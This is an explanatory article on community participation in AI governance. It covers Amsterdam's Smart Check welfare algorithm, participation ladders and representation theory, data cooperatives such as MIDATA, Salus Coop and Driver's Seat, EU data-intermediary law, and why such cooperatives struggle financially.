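# Participatory and community-led AI governance: data cooperatives, Indigenous data sovereignty and queer-led organisations

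## What it means for a community to govern AI

Through participatory governance of artificial intelligence (AI), people affected by an AI system can influence decisions about it. These people may be welfare applicants whom a city scores for fraud risk, drivers who get their jobs from an app, or speakers of a minority language whose recordings train a speech recogniser. The arrangements differ mainly in who makes the decisions. In consultation, a company or public body asks people for their views but decides for itself. In co-design, developers and affected people share the design work, usually in a project the developers started. In a community-led arrangement, the affected community starts the work, sets the aims and makes the decisions. Examples include data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and decide together how to use it; Indigenous institutions that govern data about their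 own people and language; and organisations that queer or disabled people run for themselves. In each case, it matters what power the community holds, who speaks for it and who pays.

### One welfare algorithm, decided three ways

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm that would give every welfare applicant a risk score and send the riskiest applications to investigators. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), city staff took the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. Over three meetings the members persuaded the city to cut the number of variables in the score and drop some, such as age, that could introduce bias. They still opposed the project, and in March 2022 the Council asked the city to stop,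 arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023, covering nearly 1,600 applications. It had built Smart Check to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but the system flagged more and was no better at picking out the applications that deserved scrutiny. It also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot that November.

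This was consultation, because the Council could change the tool but not refuse it. Under co-design, claimants would have worked with the data scientists to choose variables and decide which kinds of mistake mattered most. They would probably still have had no say in whether to score applicants at all, because the project existed to do that. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have backed Smart Check. If its members rejected the tool's purpose, they had little reason to help refine it.

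Under community leadership, a claimants' organisation would have started with the problems claimants saw. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime Council member, and other advocates pointed to benefits that lag behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in circumstances, and the city's distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. Claimants might have commissioned that algorithm, or none at all. Refusing an algorithm can leave existing bias in place, however. The city's own analysis found that its human caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and their process continued after the pilot ended.

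### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale for ranking such arrangements is the eight-rung ladder in Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which comes from American city planning. Arnstein drew on three federal programmes: urban renewal, the anti-poverty programme, and Model Cities, a programme she had advised that funded the rebuilding of poor neighbourhoods. She defined citizen participation as citizen power, meaning a redistribution of power that lets excluded people share in decisions about goals, money and programmes.

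| Rung | What happens | Example from the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials seat residents on powerless committees to win their support | Urban renewal committees whose members officials lectured |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat residents as the thing that needs curing | A local anti-poverty board offered childcare sessions to a father whose baby had died after a hospital doctor sent it home |
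| 3. Informing | Information flows one way, from officials to residents | In Providence, residents gave in to an official's technical explanation of why white areas should get four playgrounds and black areas two |
| 4. Consultation | Officials collect opinions and promise nothing | In New Haven, officials called for a show of hands on each part of a proposal they had already written |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise, sometimes from a few board seats, and officials keep the right to decide | Most Model Cities advisory committees |
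| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials negotiate rules that neither side can change alone | In Philadelphia, a residents' council held 5 of 11 seats and could hold back plans until officials had settled its objections |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold a majority or a veto over a particular programme | In New Haven, a neighbourhood corporation later won 11 of 21 seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant |
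| 8. Citizen control | Residents govern the programme and negotiate any outside changes to it | An Alabama farmers' cooperative with an elected board of poor black farmers |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder of citizen participation nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Amsterdam's Participation Council reached the fifth rung, the highest form of tokenism, because its advice changed the variables but the city kept the right to decide.

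About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because angry residents demanded it. She thought partnership worked best where residents had an organised base that held its leaders accountable, money to pay those leaders, and the means to hire and fire their own lawyers and technicians. Even where residents held a majority of seats, federal rules gave the city council the final veto. She also listed objections to community control, including higher cost, separatism, opportunists who exploit their neighbours, and the risk that a community gains control of a programme without enough money to run it. She took these objections seriously, but countered them with advocates' argument that every other remedy had failed.

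### Fung's three questions

The ladder measures how much influence the public has, but it also implies that more influence is better. In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, the political scientist Archon Fung (2006) called it obsolete as an analytic tool partly for this reason, since an advisory role sometimes suits the public better than full control. He proposed asking three separate questions.

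- **Who takes part?** A meeting may be open to everyone, in which case wealthier and better-educated people tend to turn up. Organisers can instead recruit from groups that usually stay away, draw names at random, rely on unpaid volunteers with a deep interest in the matter, or invite the paid representatives of organised interests.
- **How do they deliberate?** Participants may only listen, or state the preferences they arrived with, or form new ones after studying the issue. Where the group has to reach a decision, it can bargain and vote, or exchange reasons in search of agreement. Often experts decide and the public has no part.
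- **What authority do they have?** At the low end participants only educate themselves. Above that they may sway public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them, or decide outright.

Considering the questions separately shows trade-offs that a single scale would hide. A randomly chosen jury of Amsterdammers would have resembled the city's population more closely than the Participation Council did, but it would have included few welfare claimants.

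Although Fung disagrees with Arnstein, his position is close to the top of her ladder for a system aimed at people with little political influence. One of his examples is the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, which from 1989 moved decisions about its capital budget from the city council to open neighbourhood assemblies, where poorer residents took part at higher rates than richer ones. Sewer coverage rose from 45% to 98%, though a before-and-after figure cannot show how much of that the assemblies caused. Fung concluded that a forum that helps officials learn what the public thinks can work without formal power. But where decision-makers have systematically ignored a group, he argued, replacing them works only if the participants hold direct authority, because officials typically ignore advice that threatens an unfair arrangement.

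### Decisions across the AI lifecycle

A community's authority also depends on when it is involved. The stages of the AI lifecycle are defining the problem, collecting data, building and training the model, deploying it, and evaluating it. A community could make choices at each stage, and early choices limit later ones.

When a city defines the problem, the community could decide whether to focus on fraud, unclaimed benefits or slow payment, and whether AI is a sensible response. When developers select data, the community could decide which records they may use. Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations, and Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned that a model trained on such records would reproduce the investigators' biases.

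Building the model includes choosing a definition of fairness, which specialists cannot settle by calculation. Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions, and some of them conflict, so a system that meets one must violate another. Amsterdam chose to spread wrongful investigations evenly across demographic groups. Claimants might have chosen differently, or given priority to reducing the total number of wrongful investigations.

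At deployment, a community could decide where officials may use the system, who reviews its output and how people can appeal. In evaluation, it could choose which harms to look for and what result should end the system's use. Amsterdam's analysts did not check whether Smart Check treated parents differently, and journalists who later tested the model found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

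Researchers seldom offer participants this range of decisions. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 research papers that reported participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only 8 let them influence the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds. Eight involved them in setting the system's purpose, and 3 kept community members involved throughout. No project let participants rule out AI, partly because the review selected papers about designing AI systems, and a project that a community had stopped at the outset would rarely lead to such a paper. Public and civic projects may differ. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an atlas of 131 projects, found participation most often in problem formulation, evaluation and governance.

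### Who speaks for a community

Usually a few people take part on behalf of many. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book is the starting point for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, distinguished four views of what makes someone a representative:

- Formalistic representation rests on procedure. Authorisation gives a person the standing to act for others, and accountability lets those others sanction or remove them.
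- Descriptive representation rests on resemblance, through shared characteristics or experience.
- Symbolic representation rests on the group's acceptance of the person as standing for it.
- Substantive representation rests on what the person does in the group's interest.

A welfare claimant on an advisory committee represents other claimants descriptively, by sharing their circumstances. She is their authorised representative only if they chose her by a recognised procedure, and claimants who disagree with her will want a way to vote her out. Pitkin objected that descriptive representation leaves no room for accountability.

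Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, replied that descriptive representation is sometimes worth having, such as when a group mistrusts outsiders or has not yet put its interests into words. Both are likely with a new AI system. But resemblance is always partial. Iris Marion Young gave the example of a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones.

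These distinctions matter most when comparing a people that has governing institutions with a minority that has none. An iwi, a Māori tribe or nation, has its own governing bodies, so a developer who wants to use its data can find out which one has authority to agree, and that body can refuse on the iwi's behalf. Outsiders may still bypass that body and look for a more obliging individual, and the body may not listen to minorities among its own members.

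Queer people live in every country and have no electoral roll, so a developer has nobody to ask for binding consent. According to the philosopher Wendy Salkin, a person becomes an informal representative of such a group when an audience treats them as speaking for it, sometimes without their knowledge or against their wishes. A company that invites one gay employee to give "the community's view" of a content filter has in effect appointed a representative. An organisation such as Queer in AI can offer shared experience and expertise, but queer people at large did not elect it. An election would not easily solve this, because voters and candidates would have to identify themselves as queer. Salkin gives the danger of exposure as one reason to sometimes let a person outside the group speak for it.

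### Origins in unions and social movements

The traditions behind today's participatory methods began with people who were already organised. In Norway in the early 1970s, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union to give workers more influence over the computers being brought into their workplaces. Kuhn and Winograd's *Participatory Design* (1996) recounts that this work led to a national agreement setting out unions' rights to take part in decisions about how new technology was designed and deployed. Union-backed projects followed, including DEMOS in Sweden from 1975 and UTOPIA, which the Nordic graphics workers' union set up in 1981. Pelle Ehn's *Scandinavian Design* traced this work to a commitment to industrial democracy.

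Participatory action research, in which the people under study help to direct the research, has a separate origin in Colombia. The sociologist Orlando Fals Borda concluded that social science from the global North did not fit Latin American societies, and with three colleagues he founded La Rosca, a research group that supported social movements. The US Presbyterian Church funded La Rosca, according to Participatory Methods' *The participatory research of Orlando Fals Borda*. In April 1977 he brought nearly 130 delegates to Cartagena for a meeting on action research. Over the following three years, he moved away from orthodox Marxism and towards participation "with" the people, according to Díaz-Arévalo (2022) in *In search of the ontology of participation in Participatory Action Research*.

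Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that much of this politics disappeared when North American researchers took up participatory design as a method. UTOPIA rested on a legal agreement backed by the authority of a trade union that was independent of the institution it was dealing with. A design workshop usually has no such backing, and its organiser decides what to do with the results. This leaves room for participation-washing, which means using participation to make a decision look legitimate when participants had no power over it.

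### Two reasons for participation

Advocates give two main reasons for involving affected people. The first is that they know things developers do not. Fung quotes the philosopher John Dewey's remark that the wearer of a shoe knows better than the shoemaker where it pinches. The second is that people have a right to a say in decisions that shape their lives, whether or not their involvement improves those decisions.

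Some direct evidence supports the first reason. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the United States and Britain to choose between slower welfare decisions by public servants and faster ones by an AI system that wrongly rejected more applicants. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept the AI. In the British study of 1,462 people, some participants predicted the other group's answers and could earn money for accuracy. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' acceptance of AI by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale, while claimants' predictions about non-claimants were off by a statistically insignificant 0.9 points. The researchers found no credible evidence that knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits, improved non-claimants' predictions. In the American representative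 sample, however, both groups misjudged each other.

These gaps are small, and they support asking claimants rather than guessing. As Fung observed of Dewey's shoe, if pinching is the only issue, the wearer just has to complain. Justifying shared or full control on grounds of knowledge would require showing that people with power over a system contribute something a good survey misses, or that developers disregard survey results. The natural test is to compare the number of errors and harms in systems built with and without such control.

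No such comparison could settle whether people have a right to a say. That depends on a moral argument about who is entitled to decide, and on facts about whom a system affects, how seriously, and whether those people could have changed or stopped it. Amsterdam's Participation Council argued from both the system's possible results and people's rights. Van der Vliet said the members had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate, and the pilot confirmed that concern. They also objected that scoring applicants touched fundamental rights, which would have remained an objection even if Smart Check had worked.

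## How a data cooperative works

The members of a data cooperative own it and control it democratically. They pool their data and decide together how others may use it, which is meant to give them the power to withhold it. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on its own records of past investigations, and the people in those records belonged to no organisation with that power.

*Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) adds that members must join voluntarily and keep the rights to their own data, so the cooperative looks after the pool without owning it. The cooperative must also follow the principles of older cooperatives in farming, retail and finance, which include democratic control (typically one member, one vote), independence, and a share of the economic benefits for members. By this test, an app that pays people for their data is not a cooperative if its users cannot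 replace the people who run it.

### Trusts, commons and unions

Janssen, Cloete and Singh class several arrangements as data intermediaries because each puts another party between people and those who want to use their data. The powers that people keep differ greatly between these arrangements. The table compares four arrangements by who owns the organisation, who decides about the data, and who owes a duty to whom.

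| Arrangement | Who owns the organisation | Who decides how others use the data | Who owes a duty to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Its members | Members, by voting and through the people they elect; each may also keep a right to refuse | The board and managers, to the members |
| Data trust | No members own it; trustees hold the data, or rights over it, for beneficiaries | The trustees, within the terms of the trust deed | The trustees owe a legal duty to the beneficiaries |
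| Data commons | Varies; often a partnership or public body hosts the shared resource | The community that shares the resource, under common rules | Users must keep to the rules; any duty to the people in the data depends on those rules |
| Data union | Varies; people join in order to bargain as a group | Members give a mandate, and negotiators seek terms from a company | The negotiators, to the members who gave the mandate |

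If a drug company offered to pay for access to patients' records, the members of a data cooperative could reject the deal or vote out the board that made it. They could also approve it over the objections of a minority, unless the rules let each member withhold their own records. The beneficiaries of a data trust could not vote the deal down, but they could go to court if the trustees had broken their duty.

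Writers use "data commons" loosely. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski (2022), in *Data Commons Primer*, expect a commons to have rules for access, collective governance and a public purpose. Mendonça and colleagues' examples include a pool of environmental data that a US government agency set up with Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and a nonprofit consortium. Anyone may use it, but the public does not obviously govern it. The other labels overlap. MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative, describes itself as a trustee even though its members own it.

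### One research request at MIDATA

Researchers from ETH Zurich and the Bern University of Applied Sciences co-founded MIDATA as a nonprofit in 2015. A MIDATA account resembles a bank account. The holder deposits copies of data that others have collected about her, or lets a health app deposit data directly. According to MIDATA's *Cooperative* page, the platform encrypts every dataset, and only the account holder can access it.

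Imagine that a hospital team wants to train a model to predict relapses in multiple sclerosis, using symptom records that patients keep on their phones. Its request would go through these steps:

1. The team submits a proposal that explains what data it wants, why, and how it will protect privacy.
2. MIDATA's ethics committee, which the members elect, reviews the quality of the project and its privacy safeguards. The committee can stop the request here.
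3. If the committee approves, the team may ask account holders for their data. Each account holder agrees or refuses, and her agreement covers this project only. A second study would need a second agreement.
4. The team receives data from those who agreed, and MIDATA logs each access. Any payment goes to the cooperative, which reinvests its net profits in the platform's services.
5. An account holder who changes her mind can withdraw her data at any time.

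A study can get data through MIDATA only if both the committee and the account holder approve. A patient therefore cannot use MIDATA to release her data to a study the committee has rejected. Only law enforcement can override her control of the data.

If a patient withdraws after the hospital team has trained its AI model, removing her record from the platform does not remove what the model learned from it. When she consents, she also knows little about who will later use the model, or on whom. The ethics committee could attach conditions about later use to its approval, but someone would then have to check that the team was keeping to them after the data had left the platform.

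### Account holders and voting members

A person who opens a MIDATA account controls her own data but has no say in how the cooperative is run. To vote, she must become a member. Membership is open to residents of Switzerland and cost 40 Swiss francs in MIDATA's early years. Members make up the general assembly, the cooperative's highest body. MIDATA's *Become a member* page lists the assembly's powers, which include deciding the articles of association and choosing directors and auditors. The assembly also elects the ethics committee and can dissolve the cooperative.

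These powers concern the rules and the people who apply them. The assembly could, for example, add a ban on research for insurers to the articles, or elect a stricter committee. Under MIDATA's rules, the assembly does not decide for individuals whether to release their records.

MIDATA's membership page doesn't list the number of members or account holders, and current figures for either are hard to find. Early registrations for one app give some idea of the number of accounts. By July 2018, 8,100 people had registered for Ally Science, an app from the Bern University of Applied Sciences and University Hospital Zurich that combined users' pollen allergy symptoms with their locations. Users without a MIDATA account had to open one. Another early study followed people with multiple sclerosis through the MitrendS app. The cooperative's recent news includes prizes for a third app, SERO, but not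 the total number of studies the cooperative has served.

The 8,100 registrations show that a popular app can bring in accounts quickly, but it is unclear how many of those people wanted a say in governance. Someone who signs up to record hay fever symptoms may not realise that they can also elect a board. The number of voting members, which is missing, would be a more useful measure of democratic control.

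### Salus Coop

Salus Coop, a citizens' cooperative in Barcelona, asked people to donate health data. In a statement to Spain's parliament, Saluscoop (2020) described four years of work supported by the Mobile World Capital Foundation and other institutions. The plan was for people to manage their genetic, clinical, socio-economic and lifestyle data and donate it, on terms they thought right, to a wider range of research groups than had access at the time. The founders worked out those terms with the public, who rated more than 8,000 scenarios for donating data. This process produced a common-good data licence, an early example of a community licence.

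Under a standing licence, donors agree on conditions once and do not have to judge every request, but they set those conditions before they know what researchers will propose. Under MIDATA's project-by-project consent, account holders see each proposal but have to keep reviewing new ones. A cooperative can use both approaches, and Salus Coop's app also invited people to join particular projects.

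In November 2021 the cooperative signed an agreement with Vall d'Hebron, a large Barcelona hospital, to collect donated data for research on COVID-19. According to Vall d'Hebron's *Vall d’Hebron and Salus.Coop sign a cooperation agreement* (2021), this was the first time any citizen of Catalonia could donate data to a health research project. The Vall d'Hebron Research Institute also planned to study physical activity in people with conditions such as spinal cord injury and the after-effects of polio, possibly with data from their smartwatches. A social economy programme paid part of the cooperative's costs.

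That agreement is the latest dated evidence of Salus Coop's activity. Punt TIC, a Catalan digital-inclusion network, describes the app as available, but the description is undated. It is uncertain whether Salus Coop still operates.

### What members could earn

Both cooperatives compare giving data to giving blood. Some advocates have a more commercial aim. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), the political economist Divya Siddarth proposed cooperatives that negotiate with companies, limit who can see or buy members' data, and return the benefits to members as money, services, recognition or access. She pointed to small precedents such as Driver's Seat, whose ride-hailing drivers shared a dataset. She also argued that bargaining has to be collective because most data concerns several people at once, as an email thread or a tagged photo does.

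An invented example shows how much money might reach each person. A cooperative has 10,000 members, and a company pays it 200,000 euros for a year's licence to the pooled data. Running the platform, reviewing the company's request and dealing with members costs 150,000 euros. Each member's share is:

(200,000 − 150,000) ÷ 10,000 = 5 euros

Even with no costs, each member would receive only 20 euros, and if costs rose by a third, there would be nothing to share. Adding members would increase the payment, but never above 20 euros if the company paid that amount for each member. With costs still at 150,000 euros, a cooperative of 100,000 people could pay each of them 18.50 euros. To pay the original 10,000 members 100 euros each, the cooperative would need a fee of 1.15 million euros, nearly six times the original fee.

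The cooperative could pay only the members who released their data. If 2,000 did so, each would receive 25 euros. Patients with a rare disease might then earn money repeatedly while healthy members earned none, and members would have to decide whether that was fair. The fee depends on whether the company can get similar data elsewhere. If it can, it has little reason to accept the cooperative's price or conditions.

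Payment alone is therefore a weak reason to join, at least at prices like these. Members would need to value something else, such as research into their own illness, a useful app, or the power to refuse. MIDATA pays account holders nothing because it believes cooperatives like it work best without financial incentives. This also avoids tempting people who are short of money to release sensitive records, but it leaves the cooperative relying on account holders' interest and goodwill.

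### The law in the European Union

The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 regulates data cooperatives as one kind of data intermediation service. To qualify, an organisation must consist of individuals, one-person businesses or small and medium-sized firms, and one of its main aims must be to help these members exercise their rights over data. According to the Act's preamble, cooperatives should help members make informed choices before they consent, influence the terms that data users set, and possibly settle disagreements over data that concerns several members. A genome is one example of such data, because it also reveals information about a person's relatives.

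An intermediary may help people exercise these rights under the EU's general data protection law:

- giving and withdrawing consent
- obtaining a copy of their data
- correcting inaccurate data
- having data erased
- restricting how an organisation processes their data
- moving their data from one organisation to another

The preamble also states that these rights are personal and that people cannot waive them. A member could ask her cooperative to request her records from a company or to pass on the withdrawal of her consent, but she could not permanently sign the rights over to it. This seems to mean that a majority in the general assembly cannot consent on behalf of a member who refuses. A cooperative can bargain for its members as a group, but where the use of personal data depends on consent, it still needs each member's consent.

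An intermediary must notify a national authority before it starts operating, but does not need permission. It must stay neutral, which means it may not use the data it handles for other purposes and must keep any other business in a separate legal entity. When it connects individuals with organisations, it should also act in the individuals' best interest.

Neutrality protects members from an intermediary that wants their data for itself, but it also makes it harder for a cooperative to use the data on their behalf. A cooperative would probably need a second company to train a model on the pooled data and sell access to it. Some cooperatives may fall outside these rules, which cover services that set up commercial relationships but not businesses that transform data and license the result without connecting the suppliers and users of the data. A body that collects donated data for research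 may fit better under the Act's separate rules on "data altruism", which require it to be nonprofit and let donors be compensated only for their costs.

These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would merge the Data Governance Act into another law, the Data Act, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* sets out. The member states negotiate through the Council of the EU. A compromise text from its presidency, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 29 May, would make three changes that matter to cooperatives:

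- Registration would become voluntary. Only registered intermediaries could use the official label, and those serving individuals would still have to act in their best interest.
- Intermediaries could offer other services through a functionally separate unit instead of a separate legal entity, and micro and small firms would not need even that.
- The definitions that the draft would add to the Data Act do not mention data cooperatives.

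The presidency's reason was that the existing rules were too strict for intermediaries to find a sustainable business model. A small cooperative would have lower costs and more ways to earn money. But a company could present itself as people's agent without registering or accepting the best-interest duty that comes with registration. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* makes a similar objection on behalf of digital rights groups. Mandatory registration was supposed to back the label with enforceable obligations, and EDRi fears that the safeguards will exist in name only.

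The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament has been slower. Two of its committees produced a joint draft in June with their own new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In December, *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The Data Governance Act remains law until the two institutions agree on a text.

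Another part of the package could affect cooperatives more than the rules written for them. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that critics call the plan a blanket permission. If developers can lawfully train on data they already hold without asking anyone, they have less reason to negotiate with a cooperative. A cooperative would keep some bargaining power over data that only its members can supply, such as symptom diaries.

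### How much control members have

Two studies from 2026 are favourable to member control. In *Data Cooperatives As Data Trusts*, Werling (2026) compared an initiative for managing coolants with a data platform that architectural firms share. Cooperative rules could do much of what people usually expect of a data trust, including governing access to data and creating trust between participants. They also put the professionals who use a service on an equal footing with the companies that provide it. Werling thought the model particularly suitable for sectors made up of small and medium-sized firms. Such firms join because they need the service for their work, so they have a commercial reason to watch how others run it, whereas a patient who joined through an app has much less reason to attend meetings.

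The other study covers health data directly. Jan Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski compared several health data intermediaries in *Paradox of data commons*, and MIDATA's *My Data* page quotes his judgement that "Midata's model empowers the people involved the most." Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz (2021) had argued for public data commons in *Embedding European values in data governance*, so he was not simply an advocate of cooperatives. But MIDATA chose the quotation, and offering people formal powers doesn't mean that many of them use those powers.

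Low turnout is the obvious worry. If 200 of the invented cooperative's 10,000 members attended its assembly and a simple majority were enough, 101 people, about 1% of the members, could choose the board. They would be an even smaller share of the account holders if many of those never joined. The members who attended might also be wealthier and better educated than the rest, as Fung warned of open meetings. Researchers who want the data could also join and vote for an ethics committee that suits them. Mendonça and colleagues list member engagement among the main challenges for data cooperatives.

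Low turnout would do less damage at MIDATA than in a body that decides everything by vote, because account holders can still refuse each request to use their data. Refusing protects their own data but does not let them set the fee, replace the ethics committee or ask for research that nobody has proposed. A quorum, online voting or a randomly chosen panel of members would each make it harder for a small group to make those decisions for everyone.

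Dependence on technical staff is harder to fix by voting. Staff design the consent screen and know whether the access log is complete. MIDATA's software is open source, so outsiders can inspect it and another team could in principle take it over. Few members can read the code, though, and nobody can tell from the published code alone whether the servers run the same version. ETH Zurich and the Bern University of Applied Sciences developed the software, and the Bern university also helped launch Ally Science, which collected data through the platform. Nothing suggests that it abused this position, but an institution that both builds the system and uses the data may have a conflict of interest, so members would want someone independent to check it.

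In principle, a cooperative's members can hire and fire technicians through the board they elect, a power Arnstein thought important. But replacing the only people who understand the platform would be slow and expensive. A cheaper safeguard is to hire an outside technical auditor who reports to the assembly. If the invented cooperative spent 25,000 euros a year on this, each member's payment would fall from 5 euros to 2.50.

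## How cooperatives are funded and why some fail

Data cooperatives have to pay for software, staff and security before they have enough data to interest a buyer, and many struggle to last. In *What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives?*, Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong (2025) compared six of them and identified four factors that may decide whether a cooperative survives: its funding, the setting it works in, what it offers members, and how much it depends on large companies' platforms.

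### Driver's Seat

Hays Witt, a labour organiser, and Matt Schumwinger, a data scientist, founded the cooperative Driver's Seat in the United States in 2019. Companies such as Uber and DoorDash know what every trip pays and where demand is highest, but each driver sees only part of this information. With drivers' permission, the cooperative's free app connected to their accounts with these companies and logged their hours, mileage and pay. According to a profile by the Mozilla Foundation, one of the cooperative's funders, drivers could see their real hourly earnings and expenses and learn which hours and platforms paid best. Any user could become a member, entitled to share in profits and serve on the elected board.

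The cooperative planned to fund its app through data sales. According to DRK Foundation's *Driver's Seat*, it would sell the pooled data to local and state governments for planning and enforcement, and pay members dividends once it made a profit. Cities needed the data because they could not get it from the gig companies. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reported that by June 2021 the cooperative was selling cities aggregate data and analysis.

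Driver’s Seat grew from 2,000 users in September 2021 to more than 5,000 in December 2022, according to Orchi’s article for the Rockefeller Foundation, *Driver’s Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers’ Hands*. The cooperative's app had tracked over 5 million trips by then, and drivers reported earning 13% more on average. Rockefeller funded the cooperative, and the article mentions no comparison group. Drivers whose income rose were also more likely to keep using the app.

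Driver's Seat may have had far fewer voting members than users. Its Platform Co-op Directory entry, last updated in March 2024, lists 10 members. If these are voting members, there was about one for every 500 users. But the entry also lists 10 workers, so the member figure may refer to staff.

The income from data sales is unknown, and there is no sign that members ever received a dividend. InovaCoop's *Driver's Seat*, a Brazilian case sheet, lists selling the data to pay members among the cooperative's challenges. The cooperative's publicly known grants include one of $150,000, reported in ImpactAlpha's *Workers Lab nurtures innovations for vulnerable workers*, and one of $450,000 from the Ford Foundation (2022) for the two years to July 2024. Replacing the Ford money alone would have cost each of 5,000 users $45 a year. Drivers who really earned 13% more could have afforded that, but a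 fee would have driven some users away and left the cooperative with less data to sell.

The data did help drivers make a political case. In 2020 California's voters passed Proposition 22, which lets app companies treat drivers as contractors. McCullough, Dolber and colleagues worked with the campaign group Rideshare Drivers United to collect data from 55 drivers through the Driver's Seat app in November and December 2021. The group's own summary, *Driver-Led Prop 22 Pay Study* (2022), reports more than 12,000 rides and average earnings of $6.20 an hour after deducting expenses and the benefits drivers would have received as employees. The drivers took home more cash than this because the benefits were deducted only in the calculation. Fifty-five drivers working with a campaign group may also differ from other Californian drivers. Even so, they had pay records that did not depend on the companies'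 analysis. Groups like this can use pooled data but have little money to pay for it.

Driver's Seat seems to have stopped operating as a cooperative, although a formal closure notice is hard to find. By March 2024 the directory described it as being in "reflection and introspection" and listed funding as a challenge. The app is now part of a Princeton University research project. According to its App Store listing, Workers Algorithm Observatory's *WAO Driver's Seat*, it will always be free, and drivers can contribute their data to research on gig work. Former users of the cooperative's app have to create new accounts. The listing mentions no membership or elected board, so drivers can still use the app but apparently no longer own it. It is unclear what happened to the records of those 5 million trips. A cooperative could settle this in advance by writing into its articles who will take over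 or delete members' data if it closes.

### The Drivers Cooperative

The Drivers Cooperative in New York is a ride-hailing cooperative, not a data cooperative. Its history is still relevant because it needs an app to dispatch rides, and its members also depended on expensive software that other people wrote.

*The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026) traces that history through 16 interviews and more than six months of observation. The cooperative launched publicly in May 2021. Axios reported that its first $300,000 was mostly debt, while Tortorici reports that the money came from foundations sympathetic to cooperatives. Both may be right, since foundations also make loans. A crowdfunding campaign raised another $1.6 million. In 2022 the cooperative had revenue of $6.1 million and completed 165,000 trips. But it had recruited over 9,000 drivers, so they averaged about 18 trips each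 that year, and few can have made a living from it. Documented interviewed ten current and former workers for *The Rise and Fall of NYC’s Driver-Owned Ride-Share* (2024), and three drivers said they had earned less than the $30 an hour the cooperative guaranteed.

The cooperative spent $600,000 on its app in 2022, mostly from grants. A ride-hailing app has to continuously match drivers with passengers, track their positions and plan routes. This one had serious bugs. For example, it could not verify completed jobs, so the brokers who supplied some of the work could withhold payment. In December 2023 a driver calculated that engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month. That was about as much as the cooperative had left after paying drivers.

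Engineers in New York charged $150 to $200 an hour, while drivers earned roughly $20 to $40. Drivers wanted to spend less on the app, and engineers wanted market pay. The cooperative's rules also gave staff two seats on the board, and several drivers argued that drivers should hold most of the power. Erik Forman, its first president, left the board in October 2023.

The cooperative then split from its app. The engineers still controlled the code, and Forman worked with them through a new company to repair the app and offer it to cooperatives elsewhere. The New York cooperative stopped paying for the Google services the app needed. By summer 2024 it had only about 100 active drivers, half of them part-time, and its revenue had fallen about 60% from 2022. It had reconnected with the app by September 2025.

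Tortorici thinks the cost of building the platform under market pressure played a decisive part in the cooperative's decline, but was not the only cause. People he interviewed also blamed poor bylaws, power struggles and a lack of transparency. He is openly sympathetic to the cooperative and prefers to call its troubles a defeat rather than a failure. One case cannot show whether better management would have saved it. The cooperative had some political success. Its sister organisation in Colorado helped cut the state's registration fee for ride-hailing companies from $115,000 to $16,000.

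A data cooperative can avoid much of this expense because it does not have to match passengers with drivers in real time. But it faces the same risk of a split between members and technicians, which could do more harm if the technicians also held members' personal data. Members would be safer if the cooperative owned the code and server accounts and could hand both to another team. Open-source software like MIDATA's makes a handover easier, but the cooperative would still have to pay the new team.

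### How funders gain influence

Grants, investment and income from one large customer can all leave members' voting rights untouched while reducing what they can decide.

Because a foundation chooses what to fund and when to stop, managers who depend on its grants have good reason to design projects it will like, even if members would prefer something else. Members who pay no fees cannot put pressure on managers by withholding them. But cooperatives do not have to repay grants or share profits with the funder, and some would never start without them. In The Workers Lab's *Innovator Update*, Forman said that the gap between start-up costs and available funding puts a project like his out of reach for people who already work more than 60 hours a week. If he is right, founders will often have more time and better connections than the average member.

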